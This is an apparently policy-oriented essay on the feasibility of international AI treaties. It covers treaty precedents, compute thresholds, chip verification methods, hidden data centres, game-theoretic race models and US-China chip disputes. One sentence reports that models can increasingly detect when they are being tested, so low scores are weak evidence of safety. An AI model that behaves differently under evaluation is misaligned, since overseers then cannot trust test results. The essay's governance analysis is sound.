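Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 per cent. The protocol has no inspectors, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so scientists could not monitor an AI treaty this way.

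The protocol can also be tightened quickly, which counters the objection that treaties change too slowly for technology. A two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every party within months, without new ratification. The parties used this procedure to turn a planned halving of CFC production into a complete phase-out. States accepted this arrangement for a few industrial chemicals, but they might hesitate to let others vote on a limit for their leading AI companies.

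### Registering satellites and auditing airlines

The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, requires a state that launches a satellite to enter it in a national register and inform the UN. The entry gives the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's general function. States have registered the great majority of satellites. The convention requires them to file only "as soon as practicable", which can mean months after launch, and they commonly describe spy satellites in terms vague enough to fit almost any satellite. The convention gives nobody the power to refuse an entry or inspect a satellite.

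Countries could easily agree to an AI register on these terms. The company training its model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP might appear in it after training finished, under a general function such as "language processing". Other countries can at least check the space register by radar and telescope, but they could see only the company's data centre, not its model.

Aviation regulators have much more power. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states set common safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and each state licenses its own airlines, aircraft and pilots. Other states must recognise licences that meet the standards. ICAO has audited the regulators of all its members since 1999, and it publishes the serious failings it finds.

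Thailand shows how an audit can work even when the auditor has no power to punish. In 2015 ICAO announced that the Thai regulator had not checked the country's airlines properly. Japan and South Korea stopped new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating. Thailand overhauled its regulator and re-examined its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight is now a small fraction of what it was in the 1970s, though better aircraft and training account for much of the improvement.

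The aviation system has one advantage that an AI regime would lack. An unsafe airline needs a country's permission to land there, but people in that country can download a foreign AI model or use it over the internet.

### The accords compared

| Accord | Register | Licence | Inspection | Penalty for outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standards (1944) | National registers of aircraft | National, with mutual recognition | Audits of states | Other states can refuse flights | Far safer flying |
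| Baruch Plan (1946) | World survey of uranium and thorium | International, for safer work only | By the international owner | Punishment for violators | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear material | Left to states | IAEA inspectors | Limits on nuclear exports | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yearly reports, not legally required | None | None | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
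| Registration Convention (1975) | Satellites, after launch | None | None | None | Most satellites listed, with vague purposes |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yearly production and trade figures | National, for imports and exports | None, but scientists measure the air | Trade ban | About 99 per cent of the chemicals phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Weapons, plants and listed chemicals | States approve sites for the most dangerous chemicals | Routine and short-notice | Limits on trade in listed chemicals | Declared stocks destroyed, some weapons hidden |

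### What the successes had in common

Technologies have been easier to control where only a few producers matter. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while thousands of laboratories can grow bacteria. AI depends on few producers for now. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. But once a developer publishes a model, its supply no longer depends on a few producers, because anyone with a copy can make more.

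Visible materials help inspectors know where to look. With AI, inspectors can see large data centres but not the computations running in them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that states could eventually check compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips, but many of the necessary devices do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

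Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very risky, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that officials can monitor. AI that is risky but easy to obtain has more in common with genetic engineering. Frontier models are closer to the nuclear case today, but could become more like genetic engineering as training gets cheaper.

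**Available substitutes** made it easier to give up a technology. Refrigerator makers could switch to other coolants, and armies that destroyed their nerve gas still had other weapons. If superintelligence can do what its developers hope, no substitute exists for it, and existing models could provide only some of the benefits lost under a permanent ban. Licensing depends much less on substitutes, because approved developers can continue their work.

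**Gains for members**, such as landing rights or money for new factories, gave governments a reason to join that did not depend on goodwill. States could offer chips, computing power or market access to those that join an AI accord, but no accord offers these yet. The countries with the most advanced AI, whose membership matters most, would gain least from such offers.

The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that these conditions do not guarantee an agreement. In 1946 only one country had made a bomb, uranium was the one essential material, and members would have shared in atomic power. People had also seen what the bomb did to two cities. Hatz notes that states have no comparable agreement on the dangers of AI. The plan still failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other with its security.

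### How much the cases can prove

A sceptic can fairly object that seven accords are too few, and that anyone who already knows the results can pick conditions to match them. Four conditions, each present or absent, allow 16 combinations, and seven cases can cover fewer than half of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol had all four and the biological convention had almost none, so comparing them can't show which condition made the difference.

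Other cases would weaken the pattern. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are expensive, easy to see and built by few countries, but it lapsed after Japan gave notice in 1934. Failed negotiations are also easy to overlook because they leave no treaty behind. From the late 1970s, the superpowers tried several times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI are similarly hard to tell apart. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the events of 1946 as a single observation, and advise readers to study how people made their decisions more than the outcome.

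The cases are therefore poor evidence of how likely an AI treaty is, but much better evidence against claims that something cannot be done. One example is enough to refute the claim that states will never let foreign inspectors into private factories, or that a treaty can never tighten its limits without years of ratification.

A ban that would end once AI is safe has little precedent. Finke examined the exit terms of eight agreements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. The drafters mostly provided for states that wanted to leave early. Negotiators of a temporary ban on superintelligence would have to write the conditions for lifting it themselves, and would probably disagree about them from the start.

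## Whether the rules could be defined and compliance checked

Before negotiators could argue about when an AI accord should end, they would have to agree on what it covers. They would then need a way to check whether other countries were complying.

### Superintelligence and research in legal wording

"Superintelligence" is hard to write into law because nobody can test for it until it exists. The usual definition leaves open which mental tasks count and how far AI must exceed humans at them. MIRI's definition, based on the ability to destroy humanity, is clearer about the harm but no easier to test.

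*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also written at MIRI, argues for restraining a wider class of "catastrophically dangerous" systems. This class includes models that could cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. The last group is included because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but an official applying the definition would have to predict what strangers might do with a model years later.

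"AI research" is hard to define because it covers so many activities. A ban on new training algorithms would miss much of what makes models better, since the research group Epoch AI thinks improvements in training data may matter more. A ban that also covered data would affect people who merely collect and clean text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to help check limits on research but leaves open which research to restrict.

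Drafters can replace a vague aim with measurable limits. To prevent models that could automate AI research, Scher suggests that a rule might cap code at 5 per cent of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. An inspector could in principle check both numbers, but nobody knows whether a model that met them would be safe. Baker and colleagues make the same point about limits on compute, where inspectors might prove that a developer complied without showing that the limit prevents any harm.

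Compute is still the easiest input to write rules for. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up almost no space. AI chips are specialised and bulky enough to count, although a treaty would have to specify which chips it means. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, and say that others need to study whether people could use them to break an agreement.

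### How a compute threshold ages

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that is sensible when states sign a treaty may not be sensible two years later. If that compute falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also cites a much lower estimate, a 1.5-fold fall each year, for the initial training of small models.

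| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches a 10^26 model after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 times | 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, a company could match the model planned for 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 9 × 10^23 FLOP two years later. The training run would take 84 days on 250 H100 chips instead of 25,000, and its compute would fall just below the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

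These rates are uncertain partly because few developers publish their training compute. Researchers also disagree about what the estimates measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to two changes that help large models more than small ones. In its experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works through a set of estimates in which efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold excluding gains that depend on scale.

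If that is right, a cap on training would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests, because developers could not reach the scale at which the best methods produce their gains. Drafters shouldn't rely on this, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to models 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

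Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would in two years cover runs one twenty-fifth the size of the largest. A government that wants to supervise only the leading developers would therefore raise the threshold over time, while one that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach would have to lower it.

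Baker and colleagues think nobody can keep an AI capability out of others' reach indefinitely. They would have inspectors watch the most advanced models so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up. MIRI doubts defences would be enough.

### Thresholds based on tests

States could base the rules on what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety frameworks that require stronger security and controls on a model's release once it reaches a certain level of ability. Such a threshold would not become outdated as algorithms improve, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^23.

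Tests can also detect abilities that a model gains after its main training. Many models now give better answers if they compute for longer before replying, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing compute thresholds count the computation used in training, and that none creates a duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs.

The main weakness of tests is that a model has to be trained before it can be tested. Scher adds that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A low score is therefore poor evidence of safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field despite a low general score, and suggests separate thresholds for particular risks.

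A licensing regime can use compute to decide who must apply before training and tests to decide whether they may release the model. A prohibition has to rely much more on compute, because it applies before training.

### What inspectors would need to know

Governments currently depend on developers to report compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the figures. Two long reports examine how states could do better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China might check on each other. Baker and colleagues, whose 2025 report is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. They divide the task into four questions:

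1. Did the declared chips do the work that their owner declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did those chips do anything else?
4. Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips?

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these four questions inspectors were worst at answering, so strong checks on the other three would not make up for a weak check on that one.

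Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removed them. Scher and Thiergart think states could do this immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, because only a few plants make them.

Later, chips might report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip can be from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new and remote video inspection as relatively established. It suggests that governments use both to enforce export controls, which would test the methods before they were needed for a wider treaty.

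Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can do a form of accounting:

Unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − what the declared work required

In a year, 25,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed perform about 3.9 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). If inspectors could account for that total only to within 5 per cent, they could miss a training run of almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the European Union's threshold. Even with an error of 1 per cent, they could miss a run almost four times MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Accounting would therefore work much better for enforcing a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP than a ban above 10^24.

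Inspectors would also have to check that the declared work was real. They could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart also recommend limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow outside link, which would be enough to answer users' questions but not to join other groups in a large training run. To check this limit, inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

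### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, three based on technology and three on people. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so the others would serve as backup.

| Layer | What it could confirm | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data each chip used | Present features are probably too easy to break; many chips might need replacing |
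| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals, with repeated runs | Whether declared work explains all of the chips' activity | Needs research, new sensors and data centres trusted by both sides |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Could start soon |
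| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies that point to a violation | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Already in use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One of the quicker ones, a secure processor that engineers would attach to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would need other methods to decide whether the recordings showed a violation.

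The layers that rely on people are closer to ready because they need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Governments also know how to encourage witnesses to come forward. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and that becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the research.

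Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations, asking them to find errors or answer narrow technical questions. The interviews gave them strong reasons to doubt the first layer. One hardware specialist said that researchers had broken the security of every dedicated security chip they had obtained. Another said it was very difficult to persuade manufacturers to give up performance for security. Replacing four million H100 chips with safer ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

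An interviewee with manufacturing experience was more encouraging. Changing the design of an existing chip normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know if a government had secretly altered its chips. Interviews like these can reveal mistakes in a design, but they cannot replace testing a working device by attacking it.

### What would remain hard to see

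Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden data centres to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. Smaller data centres are harder to spot from space, and there are many more of them. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Sales records can narrow the search. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Those chips would be enough for forty clusters the size of the one in the example, though there is no sign that anyone has gathered them for a secret project. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state tried to conceal it.

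Small-scale research is even harder to find. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips. Inspectors could then search the code for large training runs for methods that were unknown when the ban began, though this would not catch anyone who had enough hidden chips.

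Modified open-weight models create a similar problem. The original developer may have used tens of thousands of chips, but other people need far fewer to run or alter a copy. For this reason, Baker and colleagues limit most of their claims to large-scale use. States would also find it hard to reverse a mistake. The parameters of a leading open-weight model take up about one terabyte, and Barnett argues that a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copy survived.

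Military sites are a political obstacle as much as a technical one. A government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its military data centres or secret research programmes even if it has nothing forbidden there. The rival would then have to trust that government, rely on spies or assume it was breaking the rules. An accord could avoid this dispute by copying the national security exemptions in existing AI rules, but these sites would then go unchecked.

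### Inspection without giving away secrets

Data centres hold commercial and government secrets, so the side being inspected wants to reveal as little as possible, while the inspector wants proof that nobody has manipulated the evidence.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspecting state would supply the chips and make sure nobody tampered with them. The inspected state would control the building and everything that left it. Inside, inspectors could run their tests on the developer's model, but they could take away only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

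Some chips offer a version of this called confidential computing, in which two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Existing versions would probably not withstand an attack by a powerful state.

Both sides would also worry that monitoring devices could be used for spying. They could agree on a simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody had added anything. Whistleblowers and interviewees could be restricted to answering questions on an agreed list. For software, Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, though the inspectors would need to trust that system. Governments could still misuse many of these powers against political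 opponents, so the treaty would have to limit who could use the information and for what purposes.

Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off, a check that reveals almost nothing about what the chips were for. Barnett describes this as a last resort, because the owner loses all use of the chips. The check gives prohibition an advantage at declared sites, where inspectors may only need to establish that no large training is taking place, whereas under licensing they have to establish which model a company trained and whether it passed its tests. But the low thresholds in MIRI's draft would require inspectors to find far smaller hidden clusters than a licensing regime would.

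Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful that compliance can be checked, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. That access also exposes more secrets, so a treaty signed soon would have to be more intrusive than one signed after engineers had developed better devices. But if states waited for those devices, better algorithms might by then allow the same AI to be built with fewer chips, and inspectors would have to detect those smaller quantities.

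### A test that could settle the question

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. To convince rival governments, a trial would need inspectors from one country working in another, at a real data centre with thousands of chips. A team from the host country would sometimes run only declared work and sometimes add a harmless training run that broke the trial's rules. A second team would try to extract the host's secrets through the monitoring equipment. Before the trial, both governments would agree on how many missed violations, false alarms and leaks they could accept.

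The trial would have to be fairly long. If inspectors caught all of 20 violations, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Catching all of 60 would lower that limit to about 5 per cent.

A separate exercise would test the search for hidden sites. Each country would set up clusters of several sizes at undisclosed locations, and the other would try to find them by the means the treaty allowed. Intelligence agencies might hold back their best methods, so the results would probably understate what they could do. The exercise would still show roughly how small a cluster inspectors could reliably find. If a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster smaller than that, no compute threshold would make the treaty verifiable, however well the inspectors performed at declared sites.

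## Whether rival states would join and stay

Reliable inspection would achieve little if the countries with the most advanced AI refused to sign an accord, or signed it and later left. Each would have to give up some progress, and would benefit mainly if its rivals did the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when a government would accept the risk that they won't.

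### Two versions of the race

Suppose two rival states can each either restrain their AI development or race ahead. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an illustrative scale where higher is better. The other state faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Promises do not help, because a state that believed its rival's promise would do best to break its own.

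Inspection and penalties can change this. Let p be the probability that others detect a state that races, and L the loss they then impose on it. A lone racer now expects 4 − pL, so restraint is at least as good an answer to restraint only if

4 − pL ≤ 3, or pL ≥ 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be at least 2. If they catch one in ten, it has to be at least 10, far more than a state could gain by cheating. The simplest penalty is for the other state to start racing too, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 1. That loss of 3 is enough if inspectors catch at least a third of violations, but the loss is smaller if they catch the cheater late and it keeps its head start.

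Penalties make mutual restraint possible but do not guarantee it. If both states cheat, neither is likely to punish the other, and each still does better by racing if the other races.

Customers can also impose the penalty. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careless developers work faster and win more of the market, but may lose all their sales if people find out. Suppose two developers compete for sales worth 4, precautions cost 1, and a careless developer works three times as fast as a careful one. Two careful developers split the sales and earn 1 each. A careless developer with a careful rival takes three-quarters of the sales, worth 3, but loses them all to the rival if discovered, so carelessness pays unless the chance of discovery is at least two in three. Import bans on unlicensed AI would work similarly.

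The first table assumes that a state benefits from winning the race. If a state that rushes might lose control of what it builds, winning alone is worth less. Lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leave the other numbers unchanged. Restraint is now the best answer to restraint, even without a penalty, while racing is still the best answer to racing. A state that thinks its rival will restrain with probability q expects

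- 3q from restraint
- 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3q ≥ 1 + q, so q must be at least one half. If winning alone were worth only 1, a probability of one third would be enough. A treaty would still need inspectors in this version of the race, but mainly to help honest states prove they are honest.

### Which race governments think they are in

A government chooses according to the danger it perceives, so the dispute over an accord is partly about which of these games states believe they are in. States also need to know each other's beliefs. If Beijing thought an unsafe race would endanger the winner but knew that Washington disagreed, it would expect Washington to race, and its best response would be to race too.

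American politicians often talk as if they were in the first game. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed new limits on chip exports as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". According to AsiaOne, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But Bessent's remark fits either game, because falling behind a racing rival is the worst outcome in both. A government that fears falling behind might still prefer mutual restraint if it could get it.

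Some company heads seem to think they are in the second game. Finke records that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Governments may also accept limits on some parts of AI more readily than on others. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. An AI system that started a war by mistake would harm its owner too, so a country has less to gain from taking that risk alone. Holding back on training frontier models is harder because the possible gains are much larger.

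Repeated dealings improve the prospects for cooperation even in the first game. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other cheats, then races in every round after that. A state that cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so restraint is the better choice if each round has more than a one in three chance of leading to another. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again, so this can work between them. It would not work if one of them believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other permanently, because there would be no later round in which to punish the winner.

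### The number of racers and what they know

These games have only two players, and neither can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

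Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

s = μ / (en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, where e is the teams' enmity, n is their number and μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with enmity and the number of teams and falls as skill matters more. With two teams and μ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging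 their projects.

More surprisingly, information usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team may take risks to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, supports the first claim, but volunteers are a poor substitute for governments.

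Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

The findings on information are a problem for accords that rely on registration alone. A register of training runs would help each country see how close its rivals were, without requiring anyone to be careful. But the United States and China already have a rough idea of each other's progress from their public models, so a register might add little to the danger. An accord could also set minimum precautions, whereas the teams in the model can cut theirs as far as they like. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. A register that recorded precautions in detail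 but capability only in broad bands would avoid some of the harm of showing rivals how close they are.

### How a limit would end

Before joining, a government would want to know how long the limits would last and whether it could leave. Finke considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, but some less advanced countries have not. The cap could end because it had achieved its purpose or because a member wanted to leave early. Negotiators should make early departure less likely and improve the chances that the cap lasts until it has achieved its purpose.

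Members could accept the same cap for different reasons. One might fear AI that escapes human control, another the loss of nuclear deterrence, and another mass unemployment. They would then disagree about when the danger had passed.

Finke compares several conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to the level of danger. A period without serious accidents is also fairly easy to check, but it is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition but is hard to define. In one study Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within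 five days.

Nobody has a good condition yet, so Finke would impose the cap for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions during that time. If members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. They would also have to agree to extend it, so a complete deadlock would apparently end the limits, whereas in MIRI's draft it would prolong them. A government most worried about lost growth would therefore find Finke's version much easier to sign, while one most worried about extinction would have reason to prefer MIRI's.

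### Leaving early

Finke would let a member leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. The main such event would be a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members should be free to respond in about that time.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 for a similar reason. The treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and President George W. Bush said it hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, which were not parties to it. A compute cap could likewise fail because of threats from outside it, even if every member complied.

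Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal, the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, or all parties consent. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress is one of the likelier events to meet those conditions.

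An exit clause makes joining less risky for each country, but it also makes the others less sure that its restraint will last. In the second game, a state holds back only if it is at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. If it is 70 per cent sure that the rival will remain a member, and 70 per cent sure that the rival will obey the rules while a member, it is only 49 per cent sure of the rival's restraint, so it races.

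The notice period also has to be long enough for others to react. The company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 chips would need about 84 days, so if it secretly started on the day its government gave notice, it would finish about five weeks before the four-month notice period ended. Inspectors would therefore have to stay until the last day. The stricter exit terms in MIRI's draft would deal with this, but a government might refuse to join on those terms.

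### Rewards and penalties

Members can also share benefits such as computing power, medical discoveries or access to their markets. Let B be the value of these benefits in the first game. If its rival has joined and will restrain, a state gets 3 + B by joining and obeying the rules, or 4 by staying out and racing, assuming that outsiders face no penalty. It will join if B is at least 1. A secret cheat, however, would get the benefits too, until somebody caught it. The condition for staying honest therefore becomes

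p × (L + B) ≥ 1

Benefits can persuade states to join without any inspection, but they help to keep members honest only if inspectors can find those that cheat.

American chip policy in 2026 shows how hard it might be to offer a reward that another government wants and trusts. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The licensed chips were still not being shipped in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). By November, Bessent was reporting that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build up its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A treaty offering China the H200 might therefore have little appeal, while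 one offering better chips would be harder to get through Congress.

Meanwhile, the United States tightened other limits. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May confirming that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. On 16 November, as Trump set off for China, the government released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Centres already renting to them at that scale have 90 days to get one. The United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or limit those countries' access to chips.

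These penalties resemble the ones proposed for jurisdictional certification, except that one government writes the rules and judges who has broken them. The November rule also aims to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, rather than to make them develop AI more carefully.

The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry had already called the rule contrary to the two countries' understandings. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

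China could retaliate against new US chip curbs by restricting exports of critical minerals. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology limits and Beijing keeps the minerals flowing. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, so it could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse.

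Each country can therefore impose a serious loss on the other, as a treaty with penalties would require. But they are already using chips and minerals in a trade dispute, and Washington cannot deter a treaty violation by threatening to withhold chips it already withholds. It could offer to restore access in return for inspection, and tighter limits make that offer more valuable. But Beijing would have reason to doubt the offer, because a rule that took effect three days after its release had just changed what Chinese companies could rent. A credible offer would need to protect compliant members against such changes, perhaps by requiring an international finding of a violation before anyone cut off their supply.

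Some evidence also suggests that the two governments can cooperate while they compete. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the chip rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that earlier meetings had led to a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. Those promises demand much less of the two governments than a cap on training would, so they are weak evidence that either would accept one.

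Stan reports that Chinese companies can still rent computing power in data centres inside the United States. That exception could be the basis for a small bargain in which a company gets access to the best chips and the host country's regulator monitors how it uses them. Beijing would probably want the same right to monitor American companies in China.

### Companies with something to gain

Some companies would make more money without an accord, and Finke expects them to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. A fixed expiry date would give them an obvious time to lobby against renewal. If they expected the limit to end, they could spend its last year preparing for much larger training runs.

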